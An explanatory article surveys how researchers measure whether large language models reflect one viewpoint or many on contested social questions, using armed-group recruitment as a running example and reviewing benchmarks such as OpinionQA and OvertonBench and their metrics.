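# Do large language models reflect a single perspective or a spread of disciplinary viewpoints on contested social questions?

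## What does it mean for a language model to have one viewpoint or many?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look up facts, but also ask them contested questions, where informed people or experts disagree over facts, values or both. The reply may follow one line of thought, blend several, or lay out the whole range. To find out which of these happens, researchers first have to decide what counts as a viewpoint and what counts as having several.

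In many civil wars, governments and aid agencies face the question of why young men join armed groups and what would lead fewer of them to join. Economists, sociologists, psychologists and military analysts have all studied it. Each field has a disciplinary viewpoint, meaning the causes, evidence and remedies that its members typically put first when they explain a social question.

### How four fields answer the question

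Economists usually begin with the opportunity cost of fighting, such as the wage a farm worker loses when he leaves to fight. If wages fall, he gives up less by fighting. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested this idea on Colombia's two largest exports. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages dropped and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. But oil production needs little labour, and violence in the oil region rose when the oil price rose instead, as did municipal revenue. Dube and Vargas call this second mechanism rapacity, because there was more income to seize.

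Opportunity cost implies that the remedy is paid work. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) evaluated a programme of farm training, capital and counselling for Liberian ex-fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer farmed more, made more profit from it and spent fewer hours on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. The men who had not received their capital and still expected a cash payment changed most, so expecting future income seems to have mattered a good deal. Training without capital appeared to do little.

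Economists, however, disagree among themselves. If unemployed men fill rebel ranks, violence should be higher where unemployment is higher. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) tested this in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found that places with more unemployment tended to have less violence. The data cover both attacks on government and allied forces and violence that kills civilians. One possible reason is that checkpoints and similar measures suppress attacks but also hurt local trade. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), the researchers caution that insurgency may still attract unemployed men, with other forces hiding the effect. Nelson (2023) compared two rebel groups in Colombia between 1989 and 2005 and found support for opportunity cost but none for grievance.

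Many sociologists object to starting from the individual. In *Why Humans Fight*, Malešević argues against biological, psychological and economic accounts that treat combatants as individual self-preservers. He traces the willingness to fight to organisations, the spread of ideologies and the emotional bonds within small groups. Other sociologists look to political institutions. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that ethnically diverse societies are no more prone to conflict than others, but that rebels are more likely to challenge states that exclude large parts of the population on ethnic grounds. Giving excluded groups a share of political power would address that cause, but a job programme would not. Viterna (2006), in *Pulled, Pushed, and Persuaded*, focused more on individuals and identified politicized, reluctant and recruited paths into the Salvadoran guerrilla army. Each arose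 from a particular combination of biography, networks and circumstances. Viterna studied women, so these paths may not apply to young men.

Psychologists tend to ask what membership does for the person who joins. The influential 3N model explains joining through need, narrative and network. Failure, rejection or a grievance can take away someone's sense that he matters, and an armed group offers him a story that justifies violence, along with comrades who respect him. A rival account starts from identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, a 2025 review, supports a version in which fusion leads to self-sacrificial violence mainly when the person also perceives a threat to the group's existence. Gómez, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups*, judge that no single scheme has won wide acceptance,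 and their own interviews suggest why. Of 44 former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka who gave a main reason for joining, 17 described coercion. In the life stories of 21 former Islamist radicals, most of them European, the researchers counted 60 reasons, of which 47 concerned personal, family or collective identity and none involved coercion. The comparison is rough, since the Tamil Tigers could give only one reason each. Still, someone whom fighters seized on the way to school and someone who was looking for a place to belong are unlikely to need the same remedy.

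Military analysts put more weight on what the state and the armed group can do. In their joint counterinsurgency manual of 2014, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps list three prerequisites of an insurgency: opportunity, motive and means. Opportunity is a significant gap in the state's control of its territory and population. To close it, a state must detect rebel organisation early and suppress it in a way that deters other potential rebels without provoking wider resistance. Means are the people, money, weapons, communications and supplies that a rebellion uses. Under motive, the manual treats grievances as necessary but insufficient, since poverty and repression are common in places with no insurgency. In a warning many sociologists would endorse, it adds that the dangerous thought is "I'm poor, this is not fair, and the government is to blame", and that new jobs do not remove the last two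 parts.

Researchers disagree here too, especially about repression and popular support. RAND, an American research organisation, examined 27 government practices across 30 recent insurgencies and found that repression could win phases of a campaign but generally failed in the long run. Material support for the insurgents often predicted the outcome better than popular sympathy did. In *Veterans, Novices, and Patterns of Rebel Recruitment*, Perkoski and Worsnop (2025) examine whom armed groups want to recruit and argue that they most need veterans at certain times, such as when they are rebuilding or fighting rivals for dominance. The number of young men willing to join is therefore a poor guide to how many will be recruited.

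### Facts, causes and values

These answers conflict in different ways, and the kind of conflict matters. Whether unemployment and violence rose together in Iraq is a factual question that better data could settle, even if existing data have not.

Disagreement about which causes matter most is harder to settle, partly because the studies explain different things. Dube and Vargas explain where and when violence rises, Wimmer and colleagues explain which states face rebellion, and Gómez and colleagues record the reasons individuals give. All of them could be right. But anyone choosing between a farm programme, a new constitution and more police posts has to judge how much each cause matters, and no single study provides that judgement.

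The question also involves values. Asking "what would reduce it" assumes that fewer recruits would be good, and someone whose ethnic group the state excludes from power may not accept that. Evidence that collective punishment works also cannot show that a government is justified in using it. A model's answer can favor one view at any of these points. It can report every study correctly and still be one-sided if it gives wages five paragraphs and political exclusion half a sentence.

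Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a related distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Because these definitions mix evidence with popularity, they suit questions of value better than questions of fact. A widespread mistake about unemployment in Iraq, for example, would count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues do allow further restrictions imposed from above, such as safety rules.

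### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probabilities come first from training on text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing documents, and training adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, this objective pushes a model towards the distribution of language in its training text. Economics articles, army manuals, newspapers and online arguments can all influence what it writes about armed groups. The influence of each source depends on how much of it the developer collected,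 and the resulting mix may not match the balance of opinion among experts.

Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant through further training, often using human ratings. People compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual method fits an average preference and so treats differences between raters as noise. They also present early evidence that this method narrows the spread of a model's answers.

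Software then writes the answer by drawing from these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "Young men join armed groups mainly because of" a model gives "poverty" a probability of 0.6, "identity" 0.3 and "fear" 0.1. Over many runs, about six in ten answers would begin with "poverty", and the rest of each answer would tend to follow from its first word. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable words. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises "poverty" to about 0.78 and lowers "fear" to about 0.02. At a temperature of 2, it takes square roots and rescales, which lowers "poverty" to about 0.47. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different explanations from the same model, so a single reply is weak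 evidence of what the model tends to write.

This process can work without one stored opinion about armed groups. Researchers can observe a model's default answer, which it writes when the prompt assigns it no role, identity or side, and how that answer changes when the prompt changes. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a given kind of person, for example "answer as a labour economist". It adds words to the text on which every later probability depends, making "wages" more likely and "solidarity" less likely, without changing the trained model.

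### Three kinds of pluralism

A language model can have many viewpoints in three senses. A single answer can present several views, the model can adopt different views when prompted, or its answers can vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Sorensen and colleagues define and name each sense.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable views within one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. A single reply about armed groups would have to include lost wages, seizable wealth, ethnic exclusion, personal ties, the search for significance, coercion and gaps in state control, along with the corresponding remedies and the conflicting evidence on unemployment. Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance,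 in which a weak claim is presented as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they noted in 2024 that models were poor at this.

Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking up a particular viewpoint when asked. The model's response must be consistent with, or follow from, a given attribute, such as a school of thought or a population. A model asked to answer as a military analyst should discuss opportunity, motive and means, not just add the word "strategic" to an essay about poverty. Divisions within fields make this hard. A faithful economist might follow Dube and Vargas or Berman and colleagues, and a model that always recites opportunity cost has reproduced a stereotype of economists. Sorensen and colleagues see the same danger of stereotyping in any attribute that is too broad, and they accept that a model steered toward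 a population may still need to give a range of answers.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as a target population does. If 40 per cent of a group of conflict researchers named political exclusion as the main cause, the model should name it in about 40 per cent of its runs. Survey-based scores measure the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the population's. This kind of pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a population, but it is less useful to an individual user, who may see one answer and never learn of the others. It also reproduces harmful views in proportion to their popularity. Someone must also choose the target population, and conflict researchers, the citizens of a country at war and the young men themselves would probably give each answer in different proportions. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected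 data on how often people give each answer.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it gives every user the same balanced survey of causes, it satisfies the Overton definition but fails the distributional one, because there is hardly any population in which everyone answers that way. A model that can answer as any expert on request may still give the same narrow account to everyone who doesn't request a particular expert.

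### Knowing many views and offering them

That last case depends on the difference between what a model can produce and what it produces without being asked for alternatives. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures both. Accessible diversity is the range of valid answers that appears under ordinary prompting, including when many users repeat the same prompt. Latent diversity is the range that appears when a tester keeps asking for a new answer and rules out all the earlier ones.

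One study tested ten models on two tasks: writing about a well-known member of a profession, and proving mathematical statements. In ten ordinary attempts at the first task, models averaged only 1.9 to 4 different valid names. Asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they kept returning Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200. Making the sampling more random barely widened the range. Asking directly for alternatives widened it for every model in the professions test, and in the most extreme case ordinary attempts had produced only about a hundredth of the range the model could produce. Under persistent probing, however, some models began to supply invalid names. For Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, 71 per cent of the names were invalid.

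The size of the gap may be quite different for armed groups, since physicists and prime numbers are not contested social questions, but the distinction still applies. Kirsten and colleagues give "Why do people lie?" as an example of a question open to psychological, social and philosophical readings, though they did not test it. They also point out that a system can represent every group and still convey little of what each group knows. For example, an answer on armed groups with one sentence per discipline could name the economists but leave out the finding that violence was lower where unemployment was higher. The model may well describe that finding accurately if a user asks about it, but a user who has not heard of it depends on the default answer.

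## How do researchers measure whose opinions a model's answers match?

Opinion polls record how many people choose each answer to a fixed question. Researchers can test a model for distributional pluralism by asking it the same question and comparing its answers with the poll results. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, OpinionQA, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), and many later studies copy its procedure.

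### From a poll question to a score

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects such as guns, race, privacy, trust in science and economic inequality. Each poll had between about 2,500 and 10,000 respondents, who also reported facts about themselves. Santurkar and colleagues used twelve of these facts, including age, income, education, religion and political party, to sort respondents into 60 overlapping groups.

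*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reprints one of the questions, which asks what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8 per cent chose "a top priority", 34.0 per cent "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2 per cent "a lower priority" and 3.9 per cent "should not be done".

The model receives the question as text, with the options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:" at the end. Researchers take the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token and rescale the four probabilities to add up to one. If a model gave the letters 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, for example, its distribution would be 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent, and the half of its probability that went to other tokens would be discarded. In OpinionQA the letters typically carried at least 30 per cent of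 the probability on average, so the discarded share can be large. Pew also lets people decline to answer. A refusal has no place on a scale of priorities, so Santurkar and colleagues compared refusal rates separately.

To measure how far apart the two distributions are, they use the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each distribution as piles of earth on numbered spots, one step apart. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels. The score then follows:

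alignment = average over all questions of [1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and N − 1 is the largest possible distance, which occurs when everyone chooses one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues call the score for a model's default answers representativeness.

They chose this distance because the options have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer than one that always picks "not at all", and a measure that ignores order would treat the two as equally wrong. But the choice has a cost. Suppose that people split 40/30/20/10 per cent over four ordered options, and compare three invented models:

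| Model's answers (per cent) | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

For the model that always picks the second option, 40 per cent of people are one step away on one side, 20 per cent are one step away on the other, and 10 per cent are two steps away. The distance is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. The second model uses every option but leans in the opposite direction from people. Matching it to them means moving 30 per cent of the answers three steps and 10 per cent one step, which gives a distance of 1.0 and a score of about 0.67. The model with no spread scores higher because its one answer is near the middle of what people think. Total variation, the share of answers that would have to change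 regardless of how far they move, ranks the two models in the opposite order.

The 25/25/25/25 model scores higher than both, although its answers contain no information about what people think. The ranking depends on the question, and on the more lopsided education question an even split would score about 0.71, while a model that always answered "a top priority" would score about 0.79. A score of 0.8 therefore means little without knowing how strategies that ignore public opinion would score on the same questions.

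### What OpinionQA found in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all since replaced. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Base models, which have learned only from raw text, came closest to the opinions of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, but OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income and non-religious people. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups fit the published description of the workers who rated answers for OpenAI. They did not claim that the raters caused the change, since OpenAI had not released the data from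 its commercial systems.

OpenAI's post-trained model text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and very conservative people less closely than davinci, a base model of the same size. The score for liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721. Liberals ranked first with text-davinci-003 only because the score for very conservative people fell further, from 0.772 to 0.661.

Much of the loss came from how little the model's answers varied. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. It did so for approval of President Biden, a level of agreement that no large group of Democrats shows. The model matched liberals and moderates better on contentious topics when Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's real answers with its most popular answer. Telling models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups helped a little on 500 contentious questions, but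 the gaps between groups remained. The lean did not hold for every topic, since text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion.

### Answer order and the even split

Some of these rankings may be side effects of the method. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They shuffled the order of the options and found that models favoured certain labels and positions, especially the letter A, whatever answer was listed there. When they averaged over the orders, base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question. An even split is about right for a person's sex but badly wrong for whether someone has given birth in the past year. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question,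 but even GPT-4, the closest to the census, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

If a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it will appear to represent whichever groups are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this on the Pew polls too. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers in their categories, while widowed people and those aged 65 or over, whom OpinionQA had found poorly represented, had the least even. They suggest that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups could also be an artefact. Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported that their results held. The objection is strongest against the base-model rankings, and there is now little evidence that a base model "speaks for" moderates or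 Catholics.

The same problem occurs with newer models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ranked 66 countries and territories by how well OLMo 3.1, an open American model, matched their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' survey answers are split almost evenly among the options.

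### Reading probabilities or asking for percentages

Liu and colleagues obtained that ranking by asking the model to write down what percentage of people would choose each option, rather than by using letter probabilities. The two methods can give different results because a model can estimate accurately how opinion divides without its own answers dividing that way. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) demonstrated this with a biased coin. The odds that models stated, and the sequences of 30 flips they wrote out, matched the coin's bias much more closely than their next-token probabilities did.

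On the World Values Survey, Liu and colleagues measured the spread of answers on a scale from 0, where every answer is the same, to 1, where answers are perfectly even. People averaged 0.77. Three open models' written percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The written percentages therefore earned better alignment scores. But on 37 per cent of questions, the model would pick a different option from the one it gave the highest written percentage. A good score on written percentages reflects how well a model can estimate a population's answers, but a user who asks it for an answer may get something quite different.

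Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared both abilities on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Three base models and their post-trained versions answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. Converted to OpinionQA's scale, the base models scored about 0.85 to 0.86 and the post-trained ones 0.77 to 0.81. An even split across the categories would have scored 0.81, so after post-training the models did no better than guessing. When asked to state percentages instead, the post-trained versions usually did better than their base models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.91.

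Stronger models have not closed the gap. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 stated percentages for groups in European opinion surveys. On average, only about 6 per cent of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey results. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer eight questions as 640 invented citizens. The models' totals differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The two studies used different questions and gave the models different information, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference between them is in the same direction as in the controlled comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues.

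### What a matching average hides

Suppose that half of a population blames poverty for crime and half wants higher welfare spending. These could be the same people or opposite halves of the population. The correlation between the two answers would be completely different in each case, but OpinionQA's score would be the same because the marginal distributions, meaning the answers to each question taken separately, are identical.

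Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models get such connections right. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The models' answers came from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model given persona prompts, and OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 trained further on Reddit posts by members of each group. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then correlated each model's whole pattern of connections with the human pattern.

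OpinionGPT generally matched the marginal distributions better, but its correlation with the human pattern was only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the persona prompts. Shuffled data gave roughly zero, and two random halves of the human survey agreed at 0.999, so noise in the poll explains almost none of the shortfall. The test covers only one small model, and because it compares group averages, it cannot show how an individual's opinions relate to one another. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) examined simulated individuals and found that language models made answers to related questions correlate more strongly than real people's answers do.

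A disciplinary viewpoint depends a good deal on how answers fit together. A model could name each cause of rebellion and each remedy as often as experts do, yet pair causes with remedies in ways that match no discipline's views.

A model could also reproduce every answer in a survey but assign the answers to the wrong people, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using the International Social Survey Programme, which asks about subjects such as religion, inequality, work and the role of government in more than 30 countries. The researchers gave each model a description of a real respondent, including age, education, occupation and religion, and had it answer as that person. Across 5,000 respondents and 555 questions, models generally chose the person's actual answer 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent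 for random guessing. GPT-4o averaged 38.5 per cent, ranging from 35 per cent on health to 44 per cent on citizenship. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These models are now old. The test is also strict, because "agree" counts as entirely wrong if the person said "strongly agree". Even the best possible forecaster would score well below 100 per cent, since two people of the same age, job and religion often disagree. People also don't always repeat their own answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives a published correlation of about 0.78 between people's first and second attempts at the same questionnaire.

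Giving a model more detail about each person helps less than one might expect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models given rich personal data on specific individuals and found that the models' answers correlated with those individuals' answers at only 0.20 on average. It cites an earlier study that used two-hour interviews and predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced them themselves. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can be accurate without capturing how people differ. If nine people in ten agree with a statement, predicting "agree" for everyone is 90 per cent accurate but doesn't identify who disagrees.

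That arithmetic also explains some of the missing spread, because the best guesses about individuals add up to a population that is too uniform. Suppose everyone in the earlier group, which splits 40/30/20/10, has the same profile. Predicting the first option for everyone is right 40 per cent of the time. Drawing answers at random in the true proportions gives the correct overall distribution but is right only 30 per cent of the time.

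*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared the spread of people's life satisfaction ratings with the spread of models' predictions. Six models received profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories, and predicted how each person had rated their life from 1 to 10. All six correctly predicted that richer people were more satisfied on average, though they somewhat overstated how steeply satisfaction rises with income. But their predictions varied too little within income groups, where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, averaged 2.17 points for people and 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models' spread was narrower than people's by between 24 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 60 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Luna.

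Yet the models mostly reproduced the differences in spread between income groups. Satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer groups, and all six models showed the same pattern after Powdthavee adjusted for each model's overall compression. In the lowest income group, the spread was 45 per cent above average in people's answers and 58 per cent above average in Claude's. Claude also exaggerated the spread at the top of the income scale. Removing income from the profiles barely changed Claude's pattern, so the pattern evidently came from other details, such as work, education and hardship.

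Powdthavee asked for the answer that each person "would most likely" give, which invites a best guess. Ordinary regressions fitted to real survey answers also narrowed the spread of answers, so at least part of the uniformity comes from predicting people one at a time and is not specific to language models. Whatever the cause, the models give a fair idea of which groups vary most but a poor idea of how many people are miserable.

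### The public, a subgroup or experts?

Every score in this section depends on which people the researchers compare the model with. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows that a match with a whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size choose option A, a model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the population's 50/50 split perfectly. Comparisons with narrower groups expose such errors, but these groups contain fewer respondents, so their percentages are less certain. GlobalOpinionQA compares models' answers with those of national populations. Other tests vary what the prompt reveals about the person asking, which can change a model's default answer.

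Public polls have a more basic limit for studying disciplinary viewpoints. OpinionQA's twelve respondent attributes include education but not occupation or field of study, so it cannot show whether a model answers like an economist or like a sociologist. Some of its questions also concern causes that both fields study, such as how much weak regulation of large corporations contributes to economic inequality. The responses show what Americans believe about that, and a model could match them perfectly while contradicting most specialists.

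On a question of values, such as how much priority education spending deserves, there is a good case for comparing a model's answers with those of the people who will live with the decision. On a question of cause and effect, experts are the better comparison, but few fields have regular polls of their members on fixed questions. Economics is an exception because it has a regular panel of academic economists. Such panels are also small. If 40 experts drawn at random from a field split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so a model whose answers differ from theirs by ten points may not differ from the field.

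## How do researchers measure how many viewpoints a written answer contains?

When someone asks a chatbot why young men join armed groups, it usually answers in several paragraphs. A multiple-choice test cannot record that the answer gave three causes, spent most of its length on one, or added a cause missing from the researchers' list. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) argue in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* that such tests also leave out how people frame their opinions and which considerations matter most to them.

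An early method of scoring free text still used fixed labels. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) had a language model sort answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". If the question were whether jobs reduce recruitment, an answer with one argument on each side would get the same "both" label as an answer that drew on economics, sociology and psychology.

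With newer, more detailed measures, researchers check which of a population's views an answer contains, sort sentences by perspective and compare them with human writing, or count the distinct claims a model makes across many answers.

### Coverage and validity

Checking an answer against a population's views requires two numbers, which Wu and Bodhwani define as follows:

coverage = (views that people hold and the answer contains) / (all views that people hold)

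validity = (views that people hold and the answer contains) / (all views that the answer contains)

In an invented example, people hold five views about why young men join armed groups, and two models each write an answer that gives four causes.

| Why young men join | Share of people who hold this view (per cent) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state excludes their ethnic group | 40 | no | yes |
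| They have little paid work to give up | 30 | yes | yes |
| They want to belong and to matter | 15 | no | yes |
| Armed groups force them | 10 | yes | no |
| The state does not control the area | 5 | yes | no |
| They want to travel | 0 | yes | yes |

Each answer contains three of the five views, so coverage is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Each also contains one view that nobody holds, so validity is 3/4, or 75 per cent. Weighting each view by the share of people who hold it lowers Answer A's coverage to 45 per cent (30 + 10 + 5) and raises Answer B's to 85 per cent (40 + 30 + 15).

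Either number is easy to raise on its own. An answer that mentions only paid work has a validity of 100 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent. An answer that lists twenty causes, including all five in the table, has a coverage of 100 per cent and a validity of 25 per cent. Unweighted coverage also depends on how finely researchers divide the views. If they split "little paid work" into "low wages" and "no money to start a farm", and Answer A mentions both, its coverage rises to 4/6, or 67 per cent, even though the answer and people's opinions are the same. Its weighted coverage stays at 45 per cent.

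Validity here means that people hold a view, whether or not it is true. For example, if nobody in the reference group knew that violence in Iraq was lower where unemployment was higher, an answer that reported this finding would lose validity.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OvertonBench, the largest test of coverage with human judges. It has 60 questions, 15 on political disputes such as gun control and tariffs and 45 on values in areas such as work, religion and family. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated eight models'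 answers from 1 to 5 on how well each represented their perspective.

An algorithm identified the viewpoints by grouping people who voted similarly on the statements, and the researchers named no positions in advance. On average, people approved of 85 per cent of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49 per cent of those from outside it. The groups therefore had real differences but overlapped a good deal.

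An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions:

OvertonScore = (coverage on question 1 + … + coverage on question n) / n

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. Combining all eight models' answers to each question would bring coverage to only 0.69.

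When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted the viewpoints by the number of people in each group, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.48. That is still below the 0.52 that a model would earn by covering only the most common viewpoint on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52. Weighting can also reverse the order of two models. On mass deportations, where the algorithm found eleven viewpoints, Gemma 3 covered six and GPT-4.1 covered four. But Gemma 3's six were held by 60 per cent of participants, and GPT-4.1's four by 77 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick also covered four viewpoints, which were held by only 7 per cent.

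Rankings also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the political questions but near the bottom on the values questions, while DeepSeek V3 did the opposite. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found o4-mini the best overall. A single ranking of models by pluralism would therefore be misleading, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

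Covering many viewpoints is different from being politically neutral. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the political questions with earlier human ratings of political slant. They found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, meaning that models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this result as proof that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. A better argument for the distinction is that a bland answer can favour neither party and still leave out most of what people think. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) map a third property in *POW*, the range of political positions that a model will argue.

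Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to predict them for the political questions. They gave it each participant's written view and some of that person's ratings of other models. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70-point error from averaging the person's other ratings.

The reported rank correlation between the models' human and predicted scores is much more encouraging, at 0.88, but the researchers replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. The other seven kept their human scores in every comparison. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and Gemini ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation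 is about 0.68. Gemini's scores for three later models, 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, are therefore rough estimates.

### Sorting sentences into perspectives

Asking people for ratings requires recruiting them. Majer and colleagues instead use existing texts, reviews of 100 books on Goodreads. Their software first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, and groups similar sentences into "aspects", such as complaints about a slow plot. It then measures how often each aspect appears in each review and groups reviews with similar mixtures of aspects into "perspectives".

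The researchers formed the groups for each book from 1,000 human reviews, then checked how many of these groups appeared in other human reviews and in reviews by five models. Across all models and prompts, the model reviews covered about 28 to 52 per cent of the perspectives, compared with 98 per cent for the other human reviews. The models' coverage of aspects varied much more, from 41 per cent upwards. Gemini 2.5, writing as a different invented person each time, covered 98 per cent of the aspects but only 34 per cent of the perspectives, combining the aspects in far fewer ways than human readers did.

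This is closer to a disciplinary viewpoint than a list of separate opinions is. A model's answers about armed groups could cover every aspect (wages, friendship, exclusion and policing) but only one perspective, if they always treated wages as the main cause and the rest as complications.

Majer and colleagues fixed the number of perspectives at five per book, so a score of 34 per cent means fewer than two of five broad groups, and a different number could give a different score. To check the aspects, they gave GPT-4.1 sets of five sentences and asked which one came from another group. It chose correctly 72 to 95 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But one of the errors they describe came from a group that mixed praise and criticism of the same thing. In text about armed groups, a similar error could put "unemployment drives recruitment" and "unemployment does not drive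 recruitment" into one aspect, and the measure would then miss the disagreement.

The human reviews that the researchers held back matter because even people often can't score 100 per cent. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared models with human samples of equal size on two creativity tests and on Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if a model's response was close enough in meaning. A second human sample covered about 89 per cent of the first on each task, while five open models averaged 35 to 47 per cent.

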